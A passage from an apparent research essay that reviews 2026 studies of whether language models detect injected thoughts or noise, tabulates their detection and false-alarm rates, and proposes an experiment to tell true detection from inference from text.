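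*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), one of several 2026 studies of larger open models, concludes that models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it was. When Qwen3-235B detected an injected thought but named the wrong word, the word was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Some of its yes answers were also plainly false. At one injection layer and strength, it claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

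*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injected thoughts to a late stage of training in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Without that stage, models reported injected thoughts about as often when there were none as when there were some. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost never reported an injection until they gave it a document explaining how a model might detect one. A similar document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained models to detect injections and got the highest detection rates, but on one test injections influenced the models more easily than before the training.

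| Study | Model | Detected the change | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 in 30 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8%, or 63.8% with its tendency to refuse removed | 0%, or 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.2%, or 0.8% |
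| Fornasiere and colleagues | Most of eight models, at the greatest strengths | At least 66% for dropout and 95.9% for noise | At most 12.6% |
| *Steering Awareness* | Models trained for the task | Up to 95.5% | None |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the strengths, questions and scoring differed. But false alarms are rare in most of them, which would be unlikely if the models were only guessing. An injected concept is also a poor stand-in for a setting, because it has content of its own. The dropout and noise results are more relevant to moods, even though the models said less about what had happened.

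### Telling detection from inference

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design is a good basis for a decisive experiment. They fixed the text of the conversation in advance, applied the injection only while the model processed the first part, and removed it before asking their question. The model could not detect the injection from its own words, because the injection had not affected them. They also read the probability of "yes" directly from the scores, which avoids the problems of sampling the answer.

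To test a setting, researchers would have to vary the setting and the text separately. They could collect passages that the model wrote at high and low settings, matched for style and topic. The model would then process each passage once at a high setting and once at a low one, and answer after the setting had returned to normal. Its answers should depend on where it gets its information:

| Setting when the text was written | Setting while the model reads it | Answer if it infers from the text | Answer if it detects the setting |
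|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | Low |
| Low | High | Low | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Low |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. With sampling temperature, we know the outcome in advance, because the same text produces the same scores at any temperature. Temperature would still be worth including as a check on the method, since any sign that the model had detected it would mean the experiment had a flaw. With a noise level or a vector like MC-PPO's, either outcome is possible.

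The researchers would also need to ask unrelated questions, to rule out a general tendency to answer "high", and to give the same passages to a second model, to find out how much the text reveals about the setting. If the setting is an input, they could give the network a false value, such as a temperature of 0.5 while the program samples at 1.5. If the network's report matched the false value, that would show that the network was detecting its copy of the setting and not the setting itself.

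Holding everything else constant is much harder in people. A drug that changed someone's β might also make her heart race, and she could infer from her heartbeat that something was different even if she made no choices. The volunteers who took citalopram for a week learned more from rewards after a win than those on placebo did, but had rated themselves no happier before the draw. Perhaps they couldn't detect the change in how they learned, but the experimenters had asked only about their mood.
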